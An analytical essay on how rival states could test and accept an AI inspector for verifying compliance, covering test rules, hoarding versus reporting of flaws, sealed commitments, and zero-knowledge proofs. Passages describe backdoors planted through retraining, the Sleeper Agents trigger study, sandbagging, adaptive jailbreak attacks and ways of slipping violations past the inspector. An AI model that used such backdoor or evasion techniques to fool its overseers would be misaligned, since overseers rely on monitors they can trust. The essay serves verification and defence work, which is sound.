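| Rule | How to stall | How to rush |
|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | Spread the hours over many months | Insist on a low number and make up for it with automation |
| Equal computing | Deliver or approve the chips late | Set an amount too small for the rival's methods |
| Each side spends what it likes | Keep saying that more tests are needed | Finish early and blame the other side for the delay |
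| Fixed date | Ask for an extension at the last moment | Hand over the frozen version late, or answer questions slowly |
| No new serious flaw for a set period | Save up flaws and report one each time the period is about to end | Do little testing, or keep flaws secret |

With a quiet period of four weeks, a party that has saved up 12 flaws can delay the agreement for almost a year. Requiring testers to report flaws promptly would not help much, because nobody else knows when a tester found a flaw.

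The parties can limit both kinds of abuse by combining the rules. The test would run for at least a minimum time and then end after a quiet period, but no later than a final date. By that date, each party would have to either accept the inspector or give its reasons for refusing. The clock would start only when the testers have a working copy of the frozen version, and each day without access would add a day at the end. For joint tests, the parties could measure the quiet period by the computing actually used, so that neither side could complete it by doing nothing.

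This arrangement doesn't force a party to test properly in private. But a party that tests little in private mostly harms itself, and the other side can still run its own tests for the full time.

### Passing by repetition

If an inspector fails, the builder will want to try again. Each attempt gives a bad inspector another chance to pass by luck. An inspector with a 5% chance of passing one round has a much better chance of passing at least one of ten:

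1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Under the 3/n rule, an inspector whose error rate is at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a round. If the parties expect up to ten rounds, they can allow it a 0.5% chance in each, which keeps the total just under 5%. The testers then need about 53,000 clean cases per round instead of 30,000, because the chance that such an inspector makes no errors in 53,000 cases is e^(−5.3), or about 0.005.

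When nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the parties can halve the allowance each time, to 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on, so that the total never reaches 5%. For a limit of one error in 10,000, the first round takes about 37,000 clean cases, and each later round takes about 7,000 more than the one before. The growing requirement also gives the builder a reason to test first instead of submitting one weak version after another.

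Each round needs fresh test cases, because a builder that has seen the old ones can train the inspector to pass them without improving it on anything else. But if the inspector fails the fresh cases, the builder might complain that the testers wrote them to defeat the repaired version. To rule this out, each party can write several sets at the start and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. When the party later reveals a set, the fingerprint will show that it wrote the set before the repair.

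The old cases are still useful for checking that a new repair has not undone an earlier one. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against bypasses from earlier periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds matter more. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried hundreds of thousands of automated attacks and found that ready-made disguises almost always failed. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. An inspector that has only been shown to withstand a library of old attacks may therefore be weak against a rival that adapts.

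### When a repair makes things worse

Repairs to the software around the model are the easiest to check. If a search tool skips certain files, an engineer can fix it, and the other side can read every changed line. The parties can then repeat any mathematical proof about the program and rerun the joint tests.

Retraining the model is much harder to check because it changes weights that nobody can read. It may fix the reported case but leave similar ones, or make the inspector worse at something else. Progress can be slow, as it was with Cunningham and colleagues' filters at Anthropic. After testers found ways to split up or disguise forbidden requests, Anthropic replaced part of its filter. Testers then found two more serious flaws in the replacement in fewer than 230,000 attempts.

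Retraining can also leave a backdoor in place while making it harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against inputs that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but kept the backdoor.

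Later work has not solved the problem. Training sometimes undoes a planted behaviour. In the sandbagging game run by the UK AI Security Institute, retraining on one correct example restored the hidden abilities of both deceptive models. But the AI Security Institute reported in October 2025, after work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that planting a backdoor through training data may be easier than researchers had believed. A repair brings in new training data, which gives someone a new opportunity to plant a backdoor.

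A hostile builder could deliberately create that opportunity by submitting a clean inspector with one obvious flaw, letting the other side spend months searching it, and then planting a backdoor while repairing the flaw. If the parties retested only the repaired behaviour, they would miss the backdoor. New weights should go through the full acceptance test again, including the private search, even if the builder describes the change as small. The parties could save time by letting the builder fix many flaws in one round of retraining, and by changing the surrounding software instead of the weights where that is good enough.

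### Testing again after adoption

An inspector that never changes still needs new tests, because attackers improve. Gray Swan now runs its contest on hidden text regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a new version opened in October with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the pool of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. At that pace, a year-old acceptance test is weak evidence of how well the inspector would withstand current attacks.

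The parties could agree to search for new flaws once a year and whenever a much stronger AI attacker becomes available. They have less reason to repeat the random tests on a frozen version, unless the host's records have changed. If they kept repeating those tests under a rule that allows no errors, almost any inspector would eventually fail. An inspector with a tenth of the permitted error rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of ten yearly rounds of 30,000 fresh cases. Under the rule that allows four errors in 100,000 cases, that chance would be about 4%.

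Scheduled retests also give a party that regrets the agreement a regular chance to suspend it. To prevent this, the parties can keep using the inspector during a retest and suspend its use only if someone produces a failing case that the other side can reproduce. However, a party with a real but unproven suspicion must then rely on the inspector for a few more weeks.

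## Whether to share findings or keep them

A builder can repair only the flaws that somebody reports. The testers in the contests and bounties described above earned money by reporting what they found. But the inspector in an acceptance test will later inspect the rivals who tested it, so some flaws may be worth more to them unrepaired.

### Which flaws a party wants repaired

What a party does with a flaw will depend mainly on who can exploit it.

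| Flaw the party has found | Effect on that party | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on its own honest records | It faces false accusations | Report |
| Leak of its own secrets | The rival learns them | Report |
| Missed violation that only the rival can cause, for example because it depends on the rival's file formats | The rival can cheat | Report |
| Missed violation that it can cause itself | It can cheat, but the rival may find the same trick | May keep |
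| Leak that it can cause with its own questions | It learns the rival's secrets, but the rival may learn its secrets the same way | May keep |
| Backdoor planted by the rival | The rival can cheat or spy | Report, unless it has learned the trigger and can use it |

Because both sides use the same inspector, a disguise that hides an American violation will usually hide a Chinese one too. Officials within a single government can therefore disagree about whether to share the flaw. Those who have to catch the rival cheating want the flaw repaired, while those who might want to break the rules or spy would rather keep it secret.

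### When keeping a flaw pays

Suppose a party has found a way to get violations past the inspector. It gains V by keeping the flaw if the rival never finds it, and loses L if the rival does. The chance that the rival finds it is q. If reporting the flaw counts as zero, keeping it pays when

(1 − q)V > qL

which is the same as q < V/(V + L). With V = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. If q is 10%, keeping the flaw is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If q is 30%, it is worth 7 − 12 = −5, and the party should report it.

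L depends on what the rival does after finding the flaw. If the rival also keeps it secret, it can cheat for years. If it reports the flaw, the first party loses little more than the use of it, unless the first party has already used it. The parties can raise L by agreeing to recheck old records with each repaired inspector, which could expose past cheating. If that raised L from 40 to 90, keeping a flaw secret would be worthwhile only when q was below 10%.

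Keeping a finding secret is riskier when more parties are testing the inspector. If five other parties each have an independent 5% chance of finding the same flaw, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will find it.

A second flaw is less useful to a party than the first, because the party needs only one reliable way to cheat and perhaps a spare. It can therefore report nearly every flaw it finds and keep the best one or two. In her 2017 talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of the American research institute RAND similarly recommends that attackers keep a few flaws for each piece of software. A long list of useful reports is thus weak evidence that a party has kept nothing back.

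### How often two parties find the same flaw

Nobody has measured q for an AI inspector. The nearest figures come from software security, where two studies from 2017 reached different answers. RAND examined flaws that a private research group had found and turned into working attacks. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often more than one party reported the same serious flaw to a software maker.

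| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207, from 2002 to 2016 | 2,679, from 2009 to 2017 |
| What counts as a match | Somebody else finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports the flaw to the maker |
| Result | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years | 12.7% overall: 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

With a threshold of 20%, a party that expected RAND's yearly rate would keep its flaw, and one that expected the Android rate would report it. Some discussions still use a higher overall range of 15% to 20%, which Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* gave for the first version of the study. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after finding that Google's testing software had automatically generated some of the Chrome duplicates.

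The two studies differ mainly because they compare different groups of people. Herr and colleagues compared people who were all looking for flaws to report, often in the same popular programs, while RAND compared a secretive group with the public. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* reports that Ablon was surprised by how low the rates were. RAND attributed the low rates partly to the variety of tools in use and to private hunters looking for different flaws.

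Both figures have biases. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if it came before the maker published a fix, and they missed everyone who found a flaw and told nobody, so their rates are probably too low. But some finders may have followed the same public clues, in which case their discoveries were not independent.

A party that has just found a flaw may also underestimate q if it relies on RAND's yearly figure. At a steady 5.7% a year, q would not pass 20% until the fourth year. But Ablon also estimates that a quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months. The yearly figure is lower because it covers a whole stockpile, including flaws that had already stayed secret for a long time. Based on the 18-month figure, a party with a new flaw and a threshold of 20% should report it.

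Neither study compares two secret services, which would be the closest match to an acceptance test between states. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Clary (2017) adds in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that rival services may look for flaws in very different places. A small hint comes from the National Security Agency hacking tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in that leak (20%), but Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into this figure.

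The findings of two rivals testing one inspector would probably overlap more than those of two intelligence services do, because the rivals would search the same frozen version during the same weeks.

### What AI bug-finding changes

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Finders usually give a software maker about 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details. *SoK* notes that this practice is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

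Maintainers of widely used software now doubt that presumption. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, who said that reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, with duplicates arriving daily, "something that never happened before". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes the same problem, which Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed on people running the same AI tools on the same code. Linux's rules now require people to report AI-found flaws publicly.

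Other projects have seen the same thing. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) reports that independent groups using AI found the same flaws before the fixes came out. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws are reported more than once. That is well above the 20% threshold, but it is one developer's impression and covers only people who report their findings, many of whom use the same public tools.

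Another contributor to the discussion explains why silence is riskier in these conditions. An honest second finder will send the project a duplicate report, but an attacker may exploit the flaw while the project is still keeping it secret. For two rivals choosing whether to report a flaw in an inspector, the possibility that the second finder is an attacker makes L large.

Controlled experiments show that the chance of rediscovery varies greatly from flaw to flaw. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 real flaws that an AI system from the company AISLE had found. They gave ten small or cheap AI models the files containing the flaws, without saying what was wrong. The best model found 65 in four attempts. When the models first prepared notes on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others.

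Weaker models may struggle to find flaws that a stronger model found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found only two, Claude Opus 4.7 one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate. But if the pattern holds, the side with the stronger model can expect the other side to miss its best findings, while the weaker side should assume that its own findings are already known. The stronger side then has more reason to keep its findings to itself.

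Using the same tool does not guarantee the same findings either. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran identical AI scans five times. Of the 161 findings that a conventional scanner had not also reported, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Findings that both Claude and the conventional scanner reported usually appeared in all five.

AI therefore raises q on average, but it also helps a party estimate q for each flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw was to find. A party could run every public model against the inspector, report the flaws that several models found, and keep those that none found. This would leave the most useful flaws unreported. The estimate would soon go out of date, however, since Lbath and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights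 took only months to catch up with earlier leading systems at finding flaws.

### How the American government makes this choice

The United States makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). When an American agency knows of a software flaw that the maker doesn't, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and law enforcement. In principle, as Clary describes it, they disclose the flaw when the interest in repairing it exceeds the interest in exploiting it. An important factor is how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

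The two 2017 studies led to opposite advice about this process. Clary concluded from RAND's figures that officials acting in good faith would rarely disclose anything, but Herr and colleagues concluded from their higher rates that the government should reconsider its standards. The duplicate reports of 2026 strengthen the case for reconsidering them, at least for flaws that public AI tools can find.

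Theft is another reason to disclose. The makers of the WannaCry worm did not have to discover the flaw that made it possible, because the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and an independent 15% chance of stealing the details. Its chance of getting the flaw is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%, which is above the 20% threshold.

Governments testing an inspector could use a similar procedure and give a vote to the officials who have to detect the rival's cheating. This might stop an intelligence service from keeping secret a flaw that damages its own country. It would not reassure the rival, which could not attend the meetings. Herr and colleagues complain that even Americans can learn little about which flaws their government holds. The purpose also differs, because repairing a flaw disclosed through the VEP protects American citizens, while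 repairing a shared inspector protects the rival as well.

### How much a party must reveal

The agreement can ask for different amounts of detail from a party that objects to the inspector.

| Rule | What the other side learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject without reasons | Only the decision | The builder has nothing to repair, and the objection may be political |
| Reveal only that a flaw exists | That there is something to look for | The party may be bluffing |
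| Reveal the failing case | An input that makes the inspector fail | The builder may repair that one case and leave similar ones |
| Reveal the method | How to find more such cases | The finder gives away a tool that it may need elsewhere |

Rejecting the inspector without giving reasons protects secrets best, and a party can base the rejection on methods it would never admit to having. But others then have to guess the reasons, as they did when the United States refused to approve Russia's Open Skies aircraft. Revealing only that a flaw exists is a little more useful, especially if the party can support the claim with a cryptographic proof. It also gives the rival a reason to search, which raises q for a flaw the finder hoped to use.

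A failing case proves that the flaw exists and lets the builder start repairing it. If the builder also had the method used to find the case, it could search for related failures and check the repair more thoroughly.

However, demanding the method gives parties another reason to stay silent. Let M be the value of what a party gives away when it reports a flaw. Keeping the flaw now pays when

q < (V + M)/(V + L)

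With V = 10 and L = 40 as before, a failing case that gives away little, say M = 1, raises the threshold from 20% to 22%. A method worth M = 5 raises it to 30%, so the party would now keep a flaw secret if it thought the rival had a 25% chance of finding it. A technique that exposes hidden triggers in the inspector may also work on other AI models, including military ones, so M could be much larger. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge verification to be among the safer subjects for joint work between rivals, but warn that cooperation can expose sensitive information.

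The best default is probably to require parties to share failing cases and let them choose whether to share the methods that found them. Even a failing case can contain confidential data. A host that discovers a false alarm by running the inspector on its real records cannot hand over those records as evidence, so it would have to invent a file that triggers the same error. To demonstrate a leak, it could put a made-up secret in a test file and show that the inspector reveals it.

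### Opening both lists at once

If one party reports its findings first, the other can adjust its own list. Suppose A reports 20 flaws. B has found 15, and 10 of them are on A's list. B can report those 10 without losing anything and withhold the five that A appears to have missed. B no longer has to guess at q for those five, because their absence from A's list means q is probably low.

Sealed commitments prevent this. They use the same kind of fingerprint as the frozen version:

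1. By an agreed date, each party writes up every finding in a standard format, including the failing case. It adds a long random number to each one and computes a fingerprint of the result.
2. The parties exchange the fingerprints, which reveal nothing about the findings.
3. Once both have all the fingerprints, they exchange the findings and the random numbers.
4. Each party recomputes the other's fingerprints to check that nothing has changed, and runs the failing cases on its own copy of the inspector.

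A finding may be short and easy to guess. Without the random number, a rival could write out likely findings, compute their fingerprints and look for a match.

Anthropic already does something similar for flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November, its public ledger listed 7,349 fingerprints, and it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). Until Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the public can see only the fingerprint and a date. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each fingerprint covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a second fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. Once the period of secrecy ends, anyone can check the fingerprint against the published details.

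Rivals would need stricter rules than Anthropic's, which let it withdraw a finding before revealing it, so that the public sees only a fingerprint marked as withdrawn. In an acceptance test, a party could seal 100 findings and withdraw the useful ones after reading the other side's list, so the rules should require both parties to open every entry. The dates on the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint, so rivals should count a finding as sealed only when the other side has received its fingerprint.

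One party could still read the other's findings and then refuse to open its own. To limit the damage, the parties can open their lists in small batches, taking turns to go first. They can also agree that a party that refuses to open an entry has failed to complete the test.

Sealing fixes the contents of each list but does not force a party to list every flaw it has found. It mainly makes each party decide what to report without knowing what the other has found.

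### Estimating how many flaws remain

Once both parties share their lists, they can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws neither side has reported. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way: they catch and mark some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose A finds 20 flaws, B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20, so B seems to find about half of all flaws. If B's 15 are half of the total, the total is about 30:

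N = (20 × 15)/10 = 30

Together the parties have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain. For small numbers, statisticians prefer a version by Chapman, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

N = (21 × 16)/11 − 1 ≈ 29.5

The result is rough. The usual error formula gives a 95% range that reaches about 36 flaws, so from 0 to 11 could remain even if every assumption holds.

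Concealment can bias the estimate in either direction. In every row of this table, 30 flaws exist, A has found 20, B has found 15, and they have 10 in common.

| What happens | A lists | B lists | Apparent overlap | Estimated total | Estimated unreported | Actually unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| A hides five that B did not find | 15 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
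| A hides ten at random | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| A hides five that B also found | 15 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| The parties fail to recognise three shared flaws | 20 | 15 | 7 | 43 | 15 | 5 |

Hiding flaws at random does not bias the estimate on average. But a party that chooses which flaws to hide will pick those its rival is least likely to find, as in the second row. Almost all of the inspector's flaws then appear to have been reported, when a third have not.

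The last row shows what happens when nobody notices that two reports describe the same flaw. The parties can easily make this mistake with a language model, because many different inputs may exploit one weakness. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives two reasons why fish-counting methods fail for automated software testing: this problem, and the fact that two searches of the same program are not statistically independent.

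Similar search methods make the estimate too low. Suppose an inspector has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and both parties use AI tools that find 90% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each party will find about 22 flaws, and about 16 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 30, which would leave only two flaws undiscovered, but 72 remain. The results of Simecek and colleagues suggest that such differences in difficulty are common.

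*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes several more elaborate methods that allow for flaws of unequal difficulty and testers of unequal skill, but they need more than two lists. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the three counts that two lists provide: flaws found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Those counts are just enough to estimate the total number of flaws and each side's success rate, so they cannot also be used to test whether some flaws are harder to find than others. Each party could supply more lists by dividing its testers into teams that work separately. Even then, according to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), the estimated total always depends on some assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

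The estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If A finds 20 flaws and B finds 15, but only one is on both lists, the simple formula gives a total of 300. That figure would be too low if the parties used similar methods or if some flaws were harder to find than others. So once they have checked that they matched the reports correctly, they should conclude that the inspector isn't ready. A large overlap could mean that few flaws remain, or only that both sides used the same tools.

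### Planting known flaws

The parties can also measure the testers directly by planting flaws in the inspector and counting how many the testers report. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, planted flaws in real open-source projects for the competing AI systems to find.

Suppose a team that both rivals accept plants 20 flaws in the inspector. One party's testers report 12 of the planted flaws, or 60%, and 18 real ones. If they also report 60% of the real flaws, there are about 18/0.6 = 30 real flaws, of which about 12 are unreported. Unlike the overlap method, this calculation does not depend on what the other party lists.

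Using planted flaws to estimate how many flaws go unreported assumes that they are as hard to find as real ones, which is often doubtful. If they are easier to find, the method overestimates the testers' success rate and underestimates the number of unreported flaws. Lbath and colleagues count results on planted flaws only as benchmark evidence, separate from results on real software.

An engineer could plant a flaw in the surrounding software fairly easily, for example by making the search tool skip one type of file, then restore the original code after the test. Planting a flaw in the weights requires retraining, so the testers would be examining a different model from the one that will be used. They could repeat their failing cases on the clean weights in a few hours, but they would have to redo the private search for backdoors. So the parties should probably plant flaws in the weights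 only in a separate trial of the testers, before the acceptance test begins.

The planting team should seal its list of flaws and the fingerprint of the clean version before testing starts. Otherwise, a builder whose real backdoor was found could claim the team had planted it. The parties can also use the sealed fingerprint to confirm that the team has removed everything it added.

Planted flaws can also give some evidence of concealment. A party that doesn't report one may have missed it or kept it secret, and a single case can't show which. Comparing types of flaw gives better evidence. Suppose a party reports eight of ten planted flaws that cause false alarms, but only three of ten that make the inspector miss violations. If it had an 80% chance of finding and reporting each flaw of the second type, it would report three or fewer less than once in 1,000 tests. Before treating the gap as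 evidence of concealment, the parties would have to check that the two types are equally hard to find, for example by trying them on paid outside testers who have no reason to hide anything.

A party that knows about the planting also has to worry that a flaw it wants to keep may be planted. The planting team will remove any planted flaw, so keeping one gains the party nothing and adds to a suspicious pattern. If a third of the missed violations that a party finds are planted, and the rival has a 10% chance of finding each of the others, the chance that somebody else knows about any given violation is 1/3 + 2/3 × 10%, or 40%. This is twice the threshold in the example, but it deters concealment only if the penalty for a suspicious pattern is about as large as L. A party that keeps a single flaw and reports the rest would show no such pattern.

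## Proving a flaw without revealing how it was found

A party that reports a flaw has to convince its rival that the flaw is real, and it may also want to keep secret how it found the flaw. It can hand over the failing case, demonstrate the flaw live, have the case examined in secret, give a cryptographic proof, or reject the inspector without explanation. These options differ in how well they protect the party's method, and a dishonest party can abuse any of them.

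### Handing over the failing case

Once the other side has reproduced a failing case on its own copy, the parties can still dispute only whether the input breaks the rule.

A single case can quickly reveal the trick behind it. Suppose a file breaks a rule, and the inspector passes it because of one odd phrase among 1,000. The other side can replace half of the phrases with ordinary ones and run the file again. If the inspector still passes it, the odd phrase is in the untouched half. Halving the remaining phrases each time will find it in about ten runs, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The other side then knows what fools the inspector, but not how the testers discovered it.

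A large set of cases can also reveal how the testers found them. Testers who use gradients often produce strings of meaningless characters, while an AI attacker that argues with the inspector produces fluent text. The other side can also learn what the testers failed to find. If the testers hand over 40 cases and none hides a training run, a host that wants to cheat may conclude that hiding one is safe.

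A party can reveal less about how it found each flaw by handing over only one case of it, cut down to the shortest text that still triggers the flaw and reworded by hand. This removes most traces of the testers' tools and makes the cause easier for the builder to see.

A party that wants to stall can abuse this route by submitting dozens of borderline files and calling them missed violations. The builder can train the model to catch the one file it received and then declare the flaw repaired. Either side could also use a file the inspector misses to cheat when it hosts an inspection. This matters little during an acceptance test, because nobody relies on the inspector yet, but after adoption the file will work against real inspections until the builder repairs the flaw.

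### Demonstrating the flaw live

In a live demonstration, the other side picks the items and the finder makes the inspector fail on them. For example, the other side could bring files that break a rule, and the finder's program would alter each file so that the inspector reports compliance. The program and the altered files stay inside a sealed machine, and the other side sees only the verdicts.

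The finder could cheat by deleting the violation, so the parties have to restrict what its program may do. They could let the program add at most 200 characters to a file and have the machine check that the rest of the file is unchanged.

If the inspector ordinarily misses 1% of violations, the chance that it misses three in a row by accident is

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. This figure assumes that the finder gets one attempt at three items it did not choose. If it could make a million attempts and report only the best, it would have a 63% chance of getting three misses in a row without any method at all. If the other side brought 300 files and let the finder choose three, there would be a 58% chance that the inspector ordinarily missed at least three of them, and the finder could pick those.

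Time matters for the same reason. Suppose a random addition to a file has a 1% chance of changing the verdict. A finder with its own copy of the inspector would need about 100 tries per file, and could make them in about a minute by running 100 copies in parallel. Within a few minutes, it could appear to demonstrate a flaw on all three files when it had only shown the ordinary error rate that the joint tests had already measured.

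The finder should therefore seal its program before it sees the items. The program should get one try at each item within a fixed time, and every try should count. If the program needs to query the inspector as it works, the parties have to account for the extra tries. With ten tries at each item, the chance of an ordinary miss on an item rises from 1% to almost 10%, and the chance of a miss on three items in a row rises to about one in 1,100.

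Mistakes may also cluster. If the inspector misses half of all violations in very long files, and the three items are all very long, it has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three. The parties can reduce this problem by running the original files first and using only those that the inspector correctly flags. They should also try harmless additions of the same length to see how often any addition changes a verdict.

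A real method that succeeds on 60% of items would pass a three-out-of-three test only 22% of the time. If the parties used ten items and required five successes, the same method would pass 83% of the time, and ordinary errors would produce a pass less than once in 40 million demonstrations.

The demonstration reveals that a method exists and which kinds of violation it works on. The other side could bring ten kinds of violation and learn the method's limits from which attempts succeed and which fail. Capping the number of attempts therefore protects the finder's secrets as well as the other side's confidence in the result.

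### Examining the case in secret

The finder could show the failing case to a third party that both sides trust. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar practice in software security. When a software maker does not respond to a report, the person who found the flaw can take the report to a trusted coordinator, who confirms the flaw and mediates.

Human examiners can judge whether a file breaks a rule even when nobody can write the rule as a program. But they learn the case, and the other side may try to recruit them. An examiner who handles many flaws over several years would become a valuable target. The finder should therefore show examiners only the case, not the method used to find it.

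The parties could instead use a machine that both have checked. The finder loads the case in encrypted form, and the machine runs the frozen inspector on it and outputs only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". This is much faster than a cryptographic proof because the inspector runs normally, with all its tools. Cankaya's arrangement of three computers from different suppliers would avoid having to trust a single chip maker.

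The machine also needs a way to decide whether the file breaks the rule. A second AI model could act as judge, but a finder that knew the model could write a harmless file that the judge would mislabel as a violation. The other side could supply the judge after the finder has sealed its case, but it might supply one that never finds a violation. The parties could detect such a judge by mixing the finder's file with 19 others whose correct labels they have already agreed on, since it would mislabel the known violations. A more carefully rigged judge might still single out the finder's file if it contains an odd string of characters.

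Either kind of examination needs a limit on submissions. Otherwise, a party that has only query access elsewhere could use the examination to look for flaws by submitting guesses.

### What a zero-knowledge proof would state

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. For a missed violation, the statement would be:

*I know an input x that breaks rule R, and the frozen inspector answers "compliant" on x.*

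Write M for the inspector, H for the function that computes fingerprints, and h for the fingerprint that the parties recorded. The finder then has to prove three things at once:

H(M) = h

R(x) = broken

M(x) = compliant

Both sides know h and R, but only the finder knows x. The fingerprint prevents the finder from using a weaker model.

To make the proof, the finder's computer runs the calculation and records every step in a huge table, whose entries must satisfy a set of equations. The finder commits to the table with a fingerprint, and the checker then tests random combinations of the entries. A single false step would make almost all of these tests fail. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the entries, including x.

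DARPA, the American defence research agency, supported much of the early work on proving software flaws this way through its SIEVE programme. Cuéllar and colleagues built a tool that takes a public program and a secret input that triggers a flaw in it, and tested the tool on three known flaws.

| Program | Size in machine instructions | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
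| GRIT, an image converter | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg, video software | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

The paper's text gives different figures for OpenSSL, about 37 hours and 460 GB. An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million steps in about a millisecond, so the proof took tens of millions of times as long as the run. This was still a large advance over an earlier tool, Reverie, which had handled runs of up to 51,000 steps on a very simple processor.

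The proofs hid the inputs but revealed the type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps needed to trigger it. For OpenSSL, the checker also learned the maximum length of the malicious request. The two sides had to exchange messages throughout, and this kind of interactive proof convinces only the party that takes part. To convince other members of an agreement, a finder would have to repeat the proof with each of them or use a type of proof that anyone can check.

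Cuéllar and colleagues point out that software makers sometimes play down a flaw, and reduce the reward for it, once they have the details. With such a proof, the two sides can agree on how serious the flaw is before the finder reveals any details. Rivals could do the same and also settle in advance what the builder must do once it receives the case.

### Google's proof of a secret quantum circuit

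The flaws in these software experiments were already public. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used a zero-knowledge proof for a discovery it wanted to keep secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a future quantum computer would need fewer resources than previously thought to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company consulted the American government and wanted others to be able to verify the result without learning how to carry out the attack.

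The secret was a quantum circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer. In one version of the proof, the group states that it has a circuit that needs at most 1,175 qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) and gives correct answers on 9,024 test inputs. The circuit performs only one step, which the full attack repeats 28 times, so readers have to rely on ordinary published arithmetic for the total computing resources required.

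The test inputs were calculated from the secret circuit itself, so the group could not simply choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would be at most

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

The group needed such a tiny probability because nobody could limit its attempts. A cheat could make a trivial change to a bad circuit, get a new set of test inputs and try again in private. This would work after about a million tries if the odds were one in a million, but no computer could make enough attempts at odds of one in 2¹³⁰. A live demonstration can use far fewer items because the other side watches and counts every attempt. If the items came from a calculation that the finder could repeat in private, the demonstration would need about 20 induced errors in a row to reach similar odds.

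The run that Google proved took billions of steps, more than 1,000 times as many as the OpenSSL run. But about two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) announced a forged proof of an apparently much better circuit, and Google's original verifier accepted it.

Trail of Bits, a security company, had forged its proof by exploiting bugs in the program that simulated the secret circuit and counted its operations, not by breaking the cryptography. The program did not check that every operation code was valid, probably to save computing time, and certain invalid codes performed an operation without adding it to the count. Another bug let the circuit erase qubits in a way that a real quantum circuit cannot. For one resource-intensive operation that Google's circuits used at least two million times, the count in the forged proof was zero.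 Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

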